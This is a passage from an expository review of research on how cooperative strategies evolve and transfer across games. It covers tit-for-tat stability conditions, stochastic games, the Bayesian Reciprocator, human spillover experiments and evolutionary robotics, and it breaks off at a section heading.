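A high score against a fixed set of opponents shows that a strategy suits that set. The score is better evidence of transfer if some of the opponents were held out during evolution, and better still if those opponents were strong. But two strategies with the same average score can do well against different opponents. *The performance profile* (2016) breaks down the results of Othello and iterated prisoner's dilemma players by opponent difficulty. Players evolved against random samples of opponents did well against mediocre ones, while co-evolved players did better against strong ones.

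How much a strategy should cooperate also depends on who else is playing. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, studied 195 strategies in more than 40,000 tournaments. The most important predictor of success was how often a strategy cooperated compared with the mean and median cooperation rates in the same tournament. In standard tournaments, strategies did best when they cooperated at close to those rates. When matches could end at random, they did best at only about a tenth of the median rate, so a strategy that cooperates at a fixed rate can't suit both kinds of tournament.

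Even when opponents are sampled at random, the results depend on which opponents the researcher makes possible. Chong and colleagues sampled only memory-one strategies, so their error bound doesn't cover opponents with longer memories. Every test in this section also used payoffs that stayed the same throughout a match, so a fixed rule of reciprocating could pass them all.

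## What happens when the payoffs or the game change?

A change in payoffs can undermine cooperation even if every player behaves as before. With the usual payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) and a 90 percent chance of another round, two tit-for-tat players can each expect 30 points, while a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against tit-for-tat can expect 26.3. If the temptation payoff T rises to 5.8, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat still earns 30 against itself, but the alternator earns 5.8/(1 − 0.9²) = 30.5. It can now invade a population of tit-for-tat players.

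### When tit-for-tat is stable

There are few ways to exploit tit-for-tat because its next move depends only on its opponent's last one. If the opponent cooperates while tit-for-tat is cooperating, nothing changes in the next round. If the opponent defects, tit-for-tat retaliates, and the opponent can then either keep defecting or cooperate once to restore tit-for-tat's cooperation. The best reply to tit-for-tat is therefore to always cooperate, always defect, or alternate between the two.

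Defecting always does not pay if R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w), which simplifies to

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Alternating does not pay if R/(1 − w) ≥ (T + wS)/(1 − w²), which simplifies to

w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)

If both conditions hold, no newcomer can outscore tit-for-tat in a population that plays it. The table gives a player's expected points against tit-for-tat at w = 0.9, with R = 3 and S = 0:

| Payoffs | Always cooperate | Alternate | Always defect | Lowest w at which tit-for-tat is stable |
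|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 5, P = 1 | 30 | 26.3 | 14 | 0.67 |
| T = 5.8, P = 1 | 30 | 30.5 | 14.8 | 0.93 |
| T = 5, P = 2.8 | 30 | 26.3 | 30.2 | 0.91 |

The invader gains only a fraction of a point in each of the last two rows, but the resulting populations are very different. When P is 2.8, constant defectors earn 28 points against one another, while a tit-for-tat player among them earns 25.2. If these are the only two types, defectors do better in every mixture and take over. Alternators earn only 19.5 points each against one another because they defect in the same rounds, while a tit-for-tat player facing one earns 27.5. Alternators would therefore level off at about 6 percent of the population.

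### Why scale alone should not matter

Both stability conditions are ratios of payoff differences, so multiplying every payoff by 100 doesn't change the thresholds. It doesn't change a game's equilibria either, because a player who couldn't gain by switching strategies still can't. Selection also favors the same strategies, since whichever scored higher still does.

However, the scale of the payoffs can change how strongly selection acts. Nowak's copying rule depends on the gap between two scores, so multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. Individuals then copy higher scorers more reliably and chance matters less, so a finite population may spend more or less of its time cooperating, even though no comparison between two strategies has reversed.

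A player who cooperates for small sums and defects for large ones, even though the payoff ratios are the same, is responding to something outside the payoff matrix. A person might be responding to what the money could buy, and a language model to what its training text associates with large numbers.

### Payoffs that depend on past play

In the cases so far, someone outside the game changed the payoffs, but players can also change them through their own choices, as when people who share a fishery deplete it. Theorists model this as a stochastic game, in which the players' choices in one round help determine which game they play in the next.

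Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, gave players two prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperating always costs a player 1 point, and it gives the partner 2 points in the richer game and 1.2 in the poorer one. Players play the richer game next if both cooperate, and the poorer one otherwise. In simulated populations of 100 memory-one players, neither game produced much cooperation when players repeated it on its own, but the population quickly approached full cooperation when their choices determined which game came next.

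A strategy called win-stay, lose-shift shows why. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. If one of two such players defects once, their moves differ, so both defect in the next round. Their moves now match, so both cooperate again in the round after that. A single defection therefore changes three rounds, and it is possible to add up what the defector gets:

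| Game | Three rounds of cooperation | Defecting once, then returning |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit always 2 | 3 | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 |
| Benefit always 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.4 |
| Benefit 2 after mutual cooperation, 1.2 otherwise | 3 | 2 + 0 + 0.2 = 2.2 |

Defection raises a player's payoff in the poorer game and leaves it unchanged in the richer one, but lowers it when defecting also makes the game poorer. In general, with benefits b₁ and b₂ and cost c, win-stay, lose-shift is stable if 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c.

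Cooperation depends strongly on how players' choices change the next game. Hilbe and colleagues tested all eight rules in which the next game depends only on the number of cooperators. Cooperation evolved under only two of them, in which mutual cooperation led to the richer game and mutual defection to the poorer one. They also simulated groups of four, where the value of cooperating could fall after a defection. Players cooperated 90 percent of the time if it fell at once and by the full amount, 68 to 77 percent if the fall was gradual or delayed, and only 15 percent if it never fell.

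These populations cooperate partly because defection makes their environment less rewarding. If that feedback stopped and the benefit settled at 1.2, a player who defected once against win-stay, lose-shift would earn 1.4 points instead of the 0.6 from continuing to cooperate. Win-stay, lose-shift would respond to defection as before, but its response would no longer protect it.

Knowing which game they are in can make players more or less likely to cooperate. In *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) found that cooperation requires precise information about the state of the environment in some stochastic games, but is most common in others when players have no such information. Past cooperation can also change what kind of dilemma the players face. In *The Durability of Public Goods Changes the Dynamics*,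 Brown and Taddei (2007) modeled shared resources that persist over time and found that changing how long the resources last can turn one game into another.

Learning about the partner also helps only in some cases. Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, studied a player who starts out knowing nothing about its partner's behavior. After each round, it updates its estimate of how likely the partner is to return cooperation or forgive defection in each of two games, then adopts the most likely estimate as its own rule. When the benefit of cooperation was 10 times its cost in one game and 2 times in the other, with a 90 percent chance of another round, this player resisted invasion by most strategies that seldom returned cooperation in the richer game. But it could not keep out unconditional cooperators, because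 two such players sometimes defect while learning about each other.

When Patra and colleagues let populations evolve, adding Bayesian tit-for-tat raised cooperation and kept players in the richer game more often. But they had excluded every strategy that played tit-for-tat or always cooperated in the richer game, so Bayesian tit-for-tat competed only against more selfish strategies. It also learns only about its partner's moves. If the payoffs changed so that cooperating hurt both players, it would keep matching its partner.

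### Strategies selected in several games at once

Selection in a single game does not favor strategies that also work in other games, so one remedy is to select strategies in several games at once. Bednar and Page (2005), in *Can Game(s) Theory Explain Culture?*, did this with six games that each offered a cooperative and a selfish action. Each agent was a finite-state machine that had to use the same internal states in every game, though it could start each game in a different state. Two states were enough to play any one of the six games as well as possible.

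In one of their examples, pairs of villagers fish together. They get 4 points each if both go after large fish, which takes cooperation, and 2 each if both go after small ones. If only one goes after large fish, that villager loses 2 and the other gets 6, so fishing is a prisoner's dilemma. One village also harvests fruit, and in that game the villagers do best by taking turns being selfish. Agents in that village evolved tit-for-tat in both games. In fishing, both started by cooperating and kept cooperating. In harvesting, one started selfishly and the other didn't, so copying each other's last move made them take turns.

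The second village has a fruit-picking game in which one partner does best by always being selfish and the other by always cooperating. The agents learned this, which left too few states for tit-for-tat, so both partners fished selfishly and got 2 points each instead of 4. An observer who saw only the fishing could not explain why one village cooperated, because the fishing game was the same in both.

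Changing only part of the mix of games reduced cooperation. Bednar and Page built a set of ten games, including five prisoner's dilemmas and one game where selfishness is best for everyone. In more than 70 percent of runs, the agents reached the cooperative outcome over 70 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced two of the prisoner's dilemmas with copies of the selfish game, agents cooperated more than half the time in only 3 of 50 runs, and in over 60 percent of runs they never cooperated.

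They also changed the games after the agents had evolved. Agents that had learned to take turns often kept doing so in new games where a fixed division of roles was better, though agents evolving from scratch in those games found the better arrangement. The habit persisted while selection was still running, when the population could have unlearned it. Experiments with people have looked for similar spillovers between games.

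Selection across games can produce rules that work in all of them, but it can also spread a selfish rule into games where cooperation would yield higher payoffs. The outcome depends largely on how many distinct responses an agent can hold. Bednar and Page deliberately limited this number. An agent with a larger machine could form a separate habit for each game, but those habits would not guide it in a new one.

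### The Bayesian Reciprocator

An agent that chooses its actions by looking at the payoffs can do without a separate response for each game, but it needs some idea of what its partner wants, since a refusal to help can come from selfishness or from distrust. Theory of mind is the ability to explain behavior by beliefs and desires. In *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, Qi and Vul argue that the games theorists usually study are too simple to require this ability, and that it becomes useful when payoffs vary.

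The most developed agent of this kind comes from Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*. They tested it in what they call the Game Generator, which creates a new decision for every interaction:

1. It picks two or three players, with equal probability, and makes one of them the decision maker.
2. It draws a number of possible transfers, two on average. Each has a random cost c, which averages 1 and can be zero, and a random extra benefit b, which averages 5.
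3. For each transfer and each other player, it adds an option to pay c so that this player receives c + b.
4. It adds the option of doing nothing.

The options come in random order without labels, so an agent can't learn to pick "cooperate". It has to compare the numbers.

The agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, values its own payoff plus a share of everyone else's. The share given to another player equals the agent's belief, between 0 and 1, that this player values others in the same way:

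U_i = R_i + Σ_j R_j × B_ij

Here R_i is agent i's own payoff, R_j is player j's, and B_ij is i's belief that j is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. If giving takes 1 point from the agent and adds 3 to the other player, the agent gives when −1 + 3B_ij is above zero, that is, when its belief exceeds one third. The belief starts at one half, so the agent helps strangers in this game.

The agent then learns from what the other player does. In the basic version, the other types are Selfish players, who value only their own payoff, and Altruistic players, who value everyone's equally. The agent starts by giving each of these types a 25 percent probability. It works out what each type would have done, allows for a small chance of error, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence.

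Suppose Alice moves first in the game above and keeps her point. A Reciprocator or an Altruist would have given, so she is either selfish or made a mistake. With an error rate of 2.5 percent, Bob's belief that she is selfish rises from 25 percent to about 96 percent. Now suppose Bob had moved first and kept his point. A Reciprocator in Alice's place would have taken him for selfish and kept her point too, so when Alice keeps hers, Bob is about 66 percent confident that she is a Reciprocator. Tit-for-tat would respond the same way in both cases.

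To reason this way, Bob has to know what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this endless chain by having players keep one shared set of beliefs for each group that has seen the same events. This works only if the players actually saw the same events.

Under the same utility rule, a Reciprocator needs more confidence in its partner to cooperate when T rises, as it did at the start of this section. If it expects its partner to cooperate, it will do so too when R + BR ≥ T + BS, or B ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), where B is its belief that the partner is also a Reciprocator. This is the second stability condition with B in place of w. The agent must be at least 67 percent sure at T = 5 and 93 percent sure at T = 5.8. Tit-for-tat's behavior doesn't depend on T.

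### How the Reciprocator fared under selection

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues put the three types into populations of ten, where players copied types that earned more. In the long run, Selfish players were the most common type when pairs met only once or twice, and Reciprocators were the most common when pairs met three or more times. With nine meetings, Reciprocators stayed ahead of Selfish players as long as fewer than 30 percent of actions were errors. Average payoffs rose along with the share of Reciprocators, so they were cooperating.

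The researchers then removed repetition, so players never met the same partner twice but could sometimes watch others interact. The same agent, unmodified, became the most common type once enough interactions were public. It could withstand action errors of more than 20 percent but was much more sensitive to mistakes in what players saw. Selfish players won once observers misperceived at least 7.5 percent of actions, because players who wrongly think they have seen the same events form conflicting beliefs.

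Memory-one strategies need two labeled actions, so they can't play in the Game Generator. The researchers instead compared them with the Reciprocator in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, using populations of 100 that included tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, constant defection and several other strategies. They tested one version where players move at the same time and another where they take turns. Without the Reciprocator, the most successful cooperative strategy was win-stay-lose-shift in the first version and Forgiver in the second. When the Reciprocator was included, it was the most common type under nearly all the conditions tested in both versions. Cooperation among the simpler strategies collapsed once errors exceeded 10 percent, whereas the Reciprocator still came out ahead at two to three times that rate. Constant defectors still won when matches were very short or errors very frequent.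 The results also held against every deterministic memory-one strategy.

This is strong evidence that an agent guided by payoffs can cooperate across many games without a new strategy for each. But the agent's designers, not evolution, wrote its utility function, gave it Bayesian inference and set its initial 50 percent trust in strangers, though they report that the results don't depend on that exact figure. Selection only changed how many players were of each type. The simulations show that a cooperative goal can survive selection once it exists, but not whether selection would produce one.

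The agent also started with a list of the types it might meet, and the list matched the population. In the prisoner's dilemma runs, it had working models of tit-for-tat and the other competitors. It therefore never faced an unfamiliar kind of player, the problem that defeated many of the evolved strategies in tournaments. The tests also left out an important opponent, a selfish player that plans ahead. The Selfish type considers only the present decision, so it never helps in order to be helped later. A patient selfish player could behave like a Reciprocator for as long as this benefited it and defect at the end. The researchers argue that nobody can fake the Reciprocator's behavior without adopting it, but they did not test the agent against this kind of deceiver.

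The Game Generator is less open than its endless variety suggests, because every transfer gives the receiver more than the giver loses. Helping is therefore always good for the group, and no option harms anyone but the giver. The Reciprocator's goal is also narrower than joint welfare. Once it is sure a partner is an unconditional Altruist, it gives that partner's payoff no weight, just as with a selfish one. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues themselves call it a parochial cooperator.

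They present the agent as a model of human cooperation but ran no experiment with human players. They compare it with people only in general terms, noting, for instance, that it forgives a bad act less readily early in a relationship, much as first impressions matter to people. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, come closer to testing the inference step. Their participants watched other people divide payoffs between themselves and someone else, then predicted those people's later choices across a wide, randomized range of payoffs. The researchers model this inference as Bayesian updating about traits such as self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt. The study does not test whether people then cooperate with those they judge to be cooperative.

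### Predicting transfer from one game to another

In *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026) found that similar payoffs were a poor guide to whether learning one game would help an agent in another. They tested 49 small language models on 15 games, training a separate copy of each model on each game. The training used 20,000 examples with varied payoffs and random letters for the actions, and the target was the Nash equilibrium of the game played once. They then measured how much closer each copy came to equilibrium play in the other 14 games.

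Two features of a game's equilibrium predicted the results. One is how much the equilibrium requires a player to randomize. If it assigns probability π(a) to each of n actions, the measure is

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a) / log n

which is 0 when the player should always choose the same action and 1 when all actions should be equally likely. The other feature, calculated in a similar way, is how much the player's best action depends on what the opponent does. Both are 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is always best in a single round. Both are 1 in a pure coordination game, where players only need to match.

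The researchers tested their prediction formula on games they had left out when fitting it. The two features predicted transfer to and from an unseen game better than a baseline that used only the identity of the other games. Raw payoffs did no better than the baseline. The pair of games explained 77 percent of the variation in transfer, while the choice of language model explained only 3 percent. However, the researchers chose one setting of the formula by its performance on the left-out games, which may make the predictions look somewhat more accurate than they are.

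Harmony, a game where cooperating is always the better choice for each player, shows a gap in this approach. Harmony scores 0 on both features, as do the prisoner's dilemma and two other games where the selfish action is always best. Training on any of those three helped greatly with the other two, but there was no meaningful transfer between them and Harmony. A model that had learned to look for the action that is always best should have improved in Harmony too, so the training seems to have taught something closer to a preference for the selfish action.

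In this study, equilibrium play transferred, which often means not cooperating. When a game had several equilibria, the researchers used the one in which players randomize. In a Stag Hunt, where cooperating is best if the partner also cooperates, payoffs of R = 5, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 would give a target of cooperating only a third of the time, though mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium and pays both players most. Caiata and colleagues also did not test repeated play. Raising T from 5 to 5.8 leaves both of their features at 0, because defection is still the best choice in a single round, but at w = 0.9 it makes tit-for-tat exploitable.

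## Do people carry cooperation from one game into another?

People are evolved cooperators too, and researchers can test whether their cooperation transfers by putting them in a new game. The results are harder to interpret than those of a lookup table, because people arrive with a lifetime of learned habits and keep learning during the experiment. But researchers can change people's recent experience and test whether behavior learned in one game carries over to another where it no longer benefits them.

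### From repeated games to single ones

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) had 96 people practice repeated prisoner's dilemmas for up to 20 minutes, changing partners after each game. One group played long games, with a 7/8 chance of another round and payoffs of T = 5, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. The other played short games, with a 1/8 chance of another round and T raised to 6. Tit-for-tat is stable in the long games, where it needs at least a 1/4 chance of another round. No strategy can sustain cooperation in the short games. People cooperated in 71 percent of decisions in the long games and 15 percent in the short ones.

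Everyone then made five decisions about handing money to others in games played only once. The table gives the average share of the possible amount that people handed over:

| Decision | After short games | After long games |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game: give part of 100 units to someone who has no say | 9.5% | 22.7% |
| Public goods game: pay into a pot that grows by 60 percent before four players share it | 26.2% | 39.5% |
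| Trust game, first player: send 50 units, which triple on the way | 46.2% | 54.6% |
| Trust game, second player: return part of the tripled sum | 22.1% | 33.7% |
| Ultimatum game: offer part of 100 units to someone who can reject the offer and leave both with nothing | 35.0% | 38.3% |

Across the five decisions, people handed over 38 percent after long games and 28 percent after short ones. The gap was smallest for the ultimatum offer and the first move in the trust game, where a selfish player might also have a reason to pay. The gap in the trust game's first move could have been due to chance.

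Income doesn't explain the gap, because the researchers gave short-game players a larger starting sum and they finished with slightly more money. Expectations about the other player's move can't explain it in the dictator game, because the other player doesn't make one. Dictators might still have guessed that recipients who had played the same repeated games were kind, so the researchers ran an online version with 237 people in which the recipients had not played those games. People gave 27.4 percent after playing with partners who used tit-for-tat and 16.5 percent after playing with partners who always defected.

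No group went straight to the one-off games, so the experiment can't show whether long games raised giving or short games lowered it. Peysakhovich and Rand predict that Americans without any practice would resemble the long-game group, because their daily lives already reward cooperation. If so, the experiment mostly measured the transfer of defection. A later experiment, in which 168 people played both long and short games, also suggests this, though its long games produced less cooperation than the first experiment's did. The average gift in the dictator game fell from about 25 units before the long and short games to 19 afterward, and which kind came last made no difference.

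The effect may also be brief. In earlier experiments, when people moved from games that supported cooperation to games that didn't, they cooperated more than usual at first, then quickly stopped.

### Two games at once

Bednar and Page found in simulations that a selfish game could reduce cooperation in another game played by the same agents. To test this on people, Bednar, Chen and colleagues (2010) had students play two games side by side for at least 200 rounds, with a different partner in each game (*Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games*).

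In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid 7 points each and mutual selfishness 4. In a game called Self-Interest, both players did best by being selfish, for 10 points each. In two others, Strong and Weak Alternation, players did best by taking turns being selfish, which averaged 9 and 7.5 points a round, compared with 7 for steady cooperation. How people played one game depended on the other:

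| Game | What the pair did | With one companion game | With another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both selfish | 46% (Self-Interest) | 23% (Strong Alternation) |
| Weak Alternation | Both cooperated | 31% (prisoner's dilemma) | 11% (Strong Alternation) |
| Strong Alternation, second 100 rounds | Both cooperated | 13% (prisoner's dilemma) | 1% (Self-Interest) |

There were few groups, and the first difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10), but the other two are less likely to be (p = 0.02 and 0.01). In Strong Alternation, persistent cooperation harmed the cooperators themselves. A pair that cooperated steadily, as one should in the prisoner's dilemma, earned 7 points each per round, when taking turns would have earned them 9.

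Bednar and colleagues propose a way to predict which of two games will influence the other. They use entropy to measure how much the outcomes vary when people play a game on its own. Entropy is 0 if the outcome never changes and 2 if all four possible outcomes are equally common. Self-Interest scored 0.02, the prisoner's dilemma and Strong Alternation both scored 1.68, and Weak Alternation scored 1.98. People tended to carry behavior from low-scoring games into high-scoring ones. In Self-Interest, both players were selfish 99 percent of the time, whatever other game they were playing.

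Playing two games also seems to have been harder than playing one. In the three games other than Self-Interest, the share of rounds with the best joint outcome fell from 54 percent to 36 percent. Mental effort could explain that fall, but it doesn't easily explain why people became more cooperative alongside one game and more selfish alongside another.

### The social heuristics hypothesis

In *Habits of Virtue*, the carryover showed up in only some participants. Everyone took a test of three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. For instance, if 10 printers take 10 seconds to print 10 pages, how long do 50 printers take to print 50 pages? The tempting answer is 50 seconds, but the right one is 10. The 65 people who missed at least one puzzle handed over 16 percentage points more after long games than after short ones. The 31 who solved all three handed over about the same amount either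 way.

Peysakhovich and Rand take this as support for the social heuristics hypothesis, which Rand had developed with other colleagues. In daily life, people usually deal with the same partners again, and those partners can punish cheating, so cooperation tends to be in people's own interest and becomes their intuitive response. When people stop to think about an anonymous game that they will play only once, they notice that they would do better by being selfish.

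The people who got every puzzle right still gave away about a third of what they could, 36 percent after short games and 33 percent after long ones. This fits the hypothesis badly, because they should have given less if reflection leads to selfishness. Some of their giving may have been strategic, though, since a generous ultimatum offer can be profitable.

A better test changes how long people think, instead of comparing people who already differ. In 2012, Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people contributed more to a public goods game when they had to decide quickly than when they had to wait. *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 new runs of that experiment, with these differences in contributions, in percentage points:

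| Who counts | Original experiment | 21 replications |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.37 |
| Only people who kept to the time limits | 15.31 | 10.37 |

In the replications, 66 percent of the people under time pressure missed the deadline, while only 7.5 percent of those told to wait answered too early. Excluding these people leaves the fastest third of the time-pressure group and nearly all of the other group. If people who decide quickly are more generous, the time-pressure group will then look more cooperative even if the deadline didn't affect anyone's decision. The comparison that includes everyone avoids this problem, and it showed no effect.

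Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, redesigned the time-pressure test to address such problems and found support for the hypothesis. But Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues (2020), in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 participants, including that one, and found that prompting intuition raised cooperation by only 2.2 percentage points. Six of the experiments told people to rely on emotion over reason. This instruction raised cooperation by about 15 points, perhaps because participants took it as a request to be nice. Without those six, the effect was 1 point, which could be chance. A single experiment would need about 50,000 participants to detect an effect that small reliably.

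Other reviews also find a weak effect or none. *Altruism, fast and slow?* covers 22 experiments on giving, with more than 12,000 participants, and finds that promoting intuition has an effect very close to zero. Capraro (2024), in *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, concludes that intuition favors self-preservation. People intuitively avoid being harmed, avoid harming others, and dislike ending up with less than others.

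There is little evidence that hurrying people makes them cooperate. The other half of the hypothesis, that people learn their default responses from the games they usually play, matters more for transfer and has better support. *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* describes evidence that people's intuitive choice gradually becomes defection when they are among defectors and shifts further toward cooperation when they are among cooperators.

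### Why give to a stranger once?

In *Habits of Virtue*, even people who had played short games gave almost a tenth of their money to a stranger who could do nothing in return. Theorists disagree about why people give in this situation.

One view is that this generosity is a habit applied outside the conditions that shaped it. Ancestral humans mostly dealt with people they would meet again, so selection never adapted their behavior to anonymous encounters, just as it never adapted their taste for salt to modern supplies. The social heuristics hypothesis is a version of this view in which learning within a lifetime, rather than selection, shapes the behavior.

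Delton, Krasnow, Cosmides and Tooby (2011) argue that generosity can be adaptive without any such mismatch. In their simulations, agents have only imperfect cues about whether they will meet a partner again. An agent that wrongly expects another meeting loses a little, once, while an agent that wrongly expects never to meet again loses all the benefits of lasting cooperation. Selection therefore favored agents that cooperated even when the cues pointed to a single encounter.

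Under Axelrod's payoffs, defecting at the start of a relationship can lose a player far more points than cooperating in a single encounter. Suppose the partner cooperates until the player first defects, and then defects forever. In a single encounter, cooperating earns 3 points, 2 fewer than defecting. In a relationship where each round has a 0.9 chance of being followed by another (w = 0.9), cooperating earns an expected 30 points, 16 more than defecting. If q is the chance that the encounter begins such a relationship, cooperating has the higher expected score when 16q > 2(1 − q), or q > 1/9. A player who is 85 percent sure of never seeing the partner again should therefore still cooperate.

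The result depends on how forgiving partners are. Against tit-for-tat, a player who defects and then meets the same partner again can restore cooperation by cooperating through one round of retaliation. That earns 29.3 points instead of 30. Because the loss is so small, cooperating from the start is better only if q is above 74 percent.

A third group, including the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, holds that people have real concern for others. On this account, groups with more cooperative members did better than rival groups, and cultures taught norms that people came to value for their own sake. A person who gives to a stranger then does so partly because they want the stranger to benefit, not because they have misunderstood the situation.

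*Behind the Paper* describes an experiment in which people came to the laboratory twice to share windfalls with anonymous strangers. Experience with these interactions reduced intuitive cooperation, which both accounts can explain. If generosity is a misfiring, it should fade as people get used to anonymous games. Under the uncertainty account, each visit gives people more reason to believe that nobody will find out or reciprocate. Evidence about ancestral life would distinguish the accounts better, because the misfiring view requires one-off encounters to have been rare, whereas the simulations show generosity evolving even when they are common. The uncertainty account also predicts that people will give more as the chance or the value of a future relationship rises.

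If people give out of real concern for others, they should keep giving even when they are experienced and certain of their anonymity, and their giving should depend on how much the recipient benefits. The group-selection part of that account needs evidence that ancestral groups differed enough in cooperativeness, and competed often enough, for cooperative groups to spread. The two sides may also be partly answering different questions. Delton and colleagues explain why a generous disposition would spread, and that disposition could consist of real concern.

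### Did people carry over an aim?

The giving decisions in *Habits of Virtue* don't show whether people gave out of habit or because they wanted others to do well. Giving money always benefited someone else, so either could have led to the same choices. It would help to add the payoff test from the three-agent example, where the familiar cooperative option leaves both players worse off.

The second experiment in *Habits of Virtue* comes closer to answering this question. In it, 122 new participants played long or short games, then could pay to reduce the earnings of people who had treated somebody else selfishly. Those who had played long games punished selfishness more and aimed their punishment at it more precisely. A habit of choosing the cooperative option doesn't explain this, because punishing is a different act. Peysakhovich and Rand conclude that the participants had internalized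 a norm.

Wanting the best joint outcome doesn't explain the punishment either. Each unit spent on punishment took 5 units from the offender, so the players lost 6 between them. They would not play again, so they could not benefit from any lesson. A wish for fairness or anger at rule-breakers could explain the punishment. These motives would be more flexible than tit-for-tat, but they aren't the same as wanting everyone to do well.

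## Does cooperation still evolve when it has to be carried out by a moving body?

In a matrix game, a player cooperates by choosing an option, but helping in the physical world usually takes several steps. An animal that frees a trapped companion has to notice the trouble, go over, and stay until the companion is loose. Researchers in evolutionary robotics, who use evolutionary algorithms to set the controllers of real or simulated robots, have studied whether cooperation still evolves when it takes a series of movements. In two experiments from 2016 it seldom did, though it evolved readily when the researchers reduced the same situations to a single choice.

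### Networks that only have to choose

Neural networks do evolve reciprocity when cooperating is a single output. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) evolved populations of 50 networks in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and in Snowdrift. Each network received its own and its partner's payoffs from the last round and output a probability of cooperating. Evolution could add up to ten nodes for computing and ten for memory, but each one reduced the network's fitness. They ran each game ten times, for 50,000 generations per run.

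The payoffs in this prisoner's dilemma were T = 7, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 1, so a player scores 6 or 7 if its partner cooperates and 1 or 2 if its partner defects. One node that responds to whether the last score was above 4 is therefore enough to play tit-for-tat.

Strategies resembling tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift emerged, and many of them drew on more than one past round. Cooperation rose and fell in cycles because unconditional cooperators spread among the reciprocators and defectors then exploited them. As networks grew, average cooperation fell in the prisoner's dilemma and rose very slightly in Snowdrift. McNally and colleagues point out that their model is closed, since individuals can only choose whether to cooperate within one social task.

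### Robots that can rescue each other

André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, made helping a physical act. Two simulated robots, each 7 cm across, share a square arena one meter wide with two pieces of food. A robot gains a point whenever it moves over food, and new food then appears elsewhere. Occasionally a robot gets stuck and turns from green to blue. It can break free on its own, but it does so five times faster if its partner comes within a centimeter and stays there, and the partner loses foraging time while it helps.

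In this world, a free robot gets stuck at the same rate as a stuck one frees itself, so without help a robot spends half its time stuck in the long run. If a partner were always at its side, that would fall to a sixth.

A neural network with 182 connection weights sets the speeds of a robot's two wheels from the readings of eight proximity sensors and a color camera. It has no output for helping, so to rescue its partner the robot has to detect the blue color, steer toward it, avoid getting jammed against the other robot, and wait.

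The researchers first evolved robots without memory, in populations of 100 over 500 generations. In ten runs they paired each robot with random members of the population, and in ten others with a clone of itself. Unrelated robots became good foragers but hardly ever helped. They helped even less than robots that could not see their partner and so could only help by accident, apparently because they had evolved to keep away from each other to avoid collisions. Clones evolved to help at about four times the accidental rate. They typically foraged until they detected a stuck partner, then stopped to release it. Evolution could therefore produce the movements needed to help when the benefit went to a robot with the same genes.

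André and Nolfi then gave the robots an extra input, a memory neuron, which held the share of past emergencies in which the partner had helped. Reciprocity did not evolve in any of ten simulations with unrelated partners, run for 2,000 generations. The robots again became efficient foragers, but they did not help significantly more than robots without memory, and the help a robot had received did not affect how much it gave.

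### Reciprocators made by hand

The failure would be uninteresting if the network could not express conditional helping, or if reciprocity gave robots no advantage in this arena. To check the first possibility, the researchers bred reciprocators directly. They fixed a robot's memory neuron at 1 or 0, rewarded it for helping at 1, and penalized it for helping at 0. After 1,500 generations they had a robot, which they named Reciprocator, that foraged well and helped only when the memory neuron was highly active.

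To check the second, they also bred a Selfish robot, which almost never helps, and a Helper, which always does. They measured how much each type earned with every type of partner:

| | Partner is Selfish | Partner is a Helper | Partner is a Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 152 | 205 | 160 |
| **Helper** | 132 | 198 | 175 |
| **Reciprocator** | 147 | 203 | 173 |

Selfish and Helper robots are in a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 205, R = 198, P = 152 and S = 132. A lone Reciprocator among Selfish robots earns 147 and the others 152, so selection works against it. When two Reciprocators meet, however, each earns 173, and a Selfish robot in the place of one of them would earn only 160. If Reciprocators make up a share x of the population, they outscore Selfish robots when

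173x + 147(1 − x) > 160x + 152(1 − x)

which gives x > 5/18, a little over a quarter. This is a much higher hurdle than the 5 percent or so that tit-for-tat needed with Axelrod's payoffs.

Reciprocators could still evolve despite this hurdle. André and Nolfi simulated a population of only these three types, in which one mutation could turn any type into any other. With 100 individuals, the population swung between mostly Reciprocators and mostly Selfish robots. With 10,000, it settled into a stable mixture dominated by Reciprocators.

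They also returned to the full robot simulation and inserted a ready-made Reciprocator about once per generation. In all 15 runs, reciprocity persisted and produced fairly high levels of helping. The steady supply probably helped by giving Reciprocators many chances to reach the required quarter by luck. But one newcomer per generation among 100 robots could not account for much helping on its own, so selection must have favored Reciprocators once they were common.

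The logic of the matrix game therefore carries over to moving robots. The payoffs have the same structure, and reciprocators do well once there are enough of them. But the assumption that evolution will produce reciprocators does not carry over.

### The fitness valley

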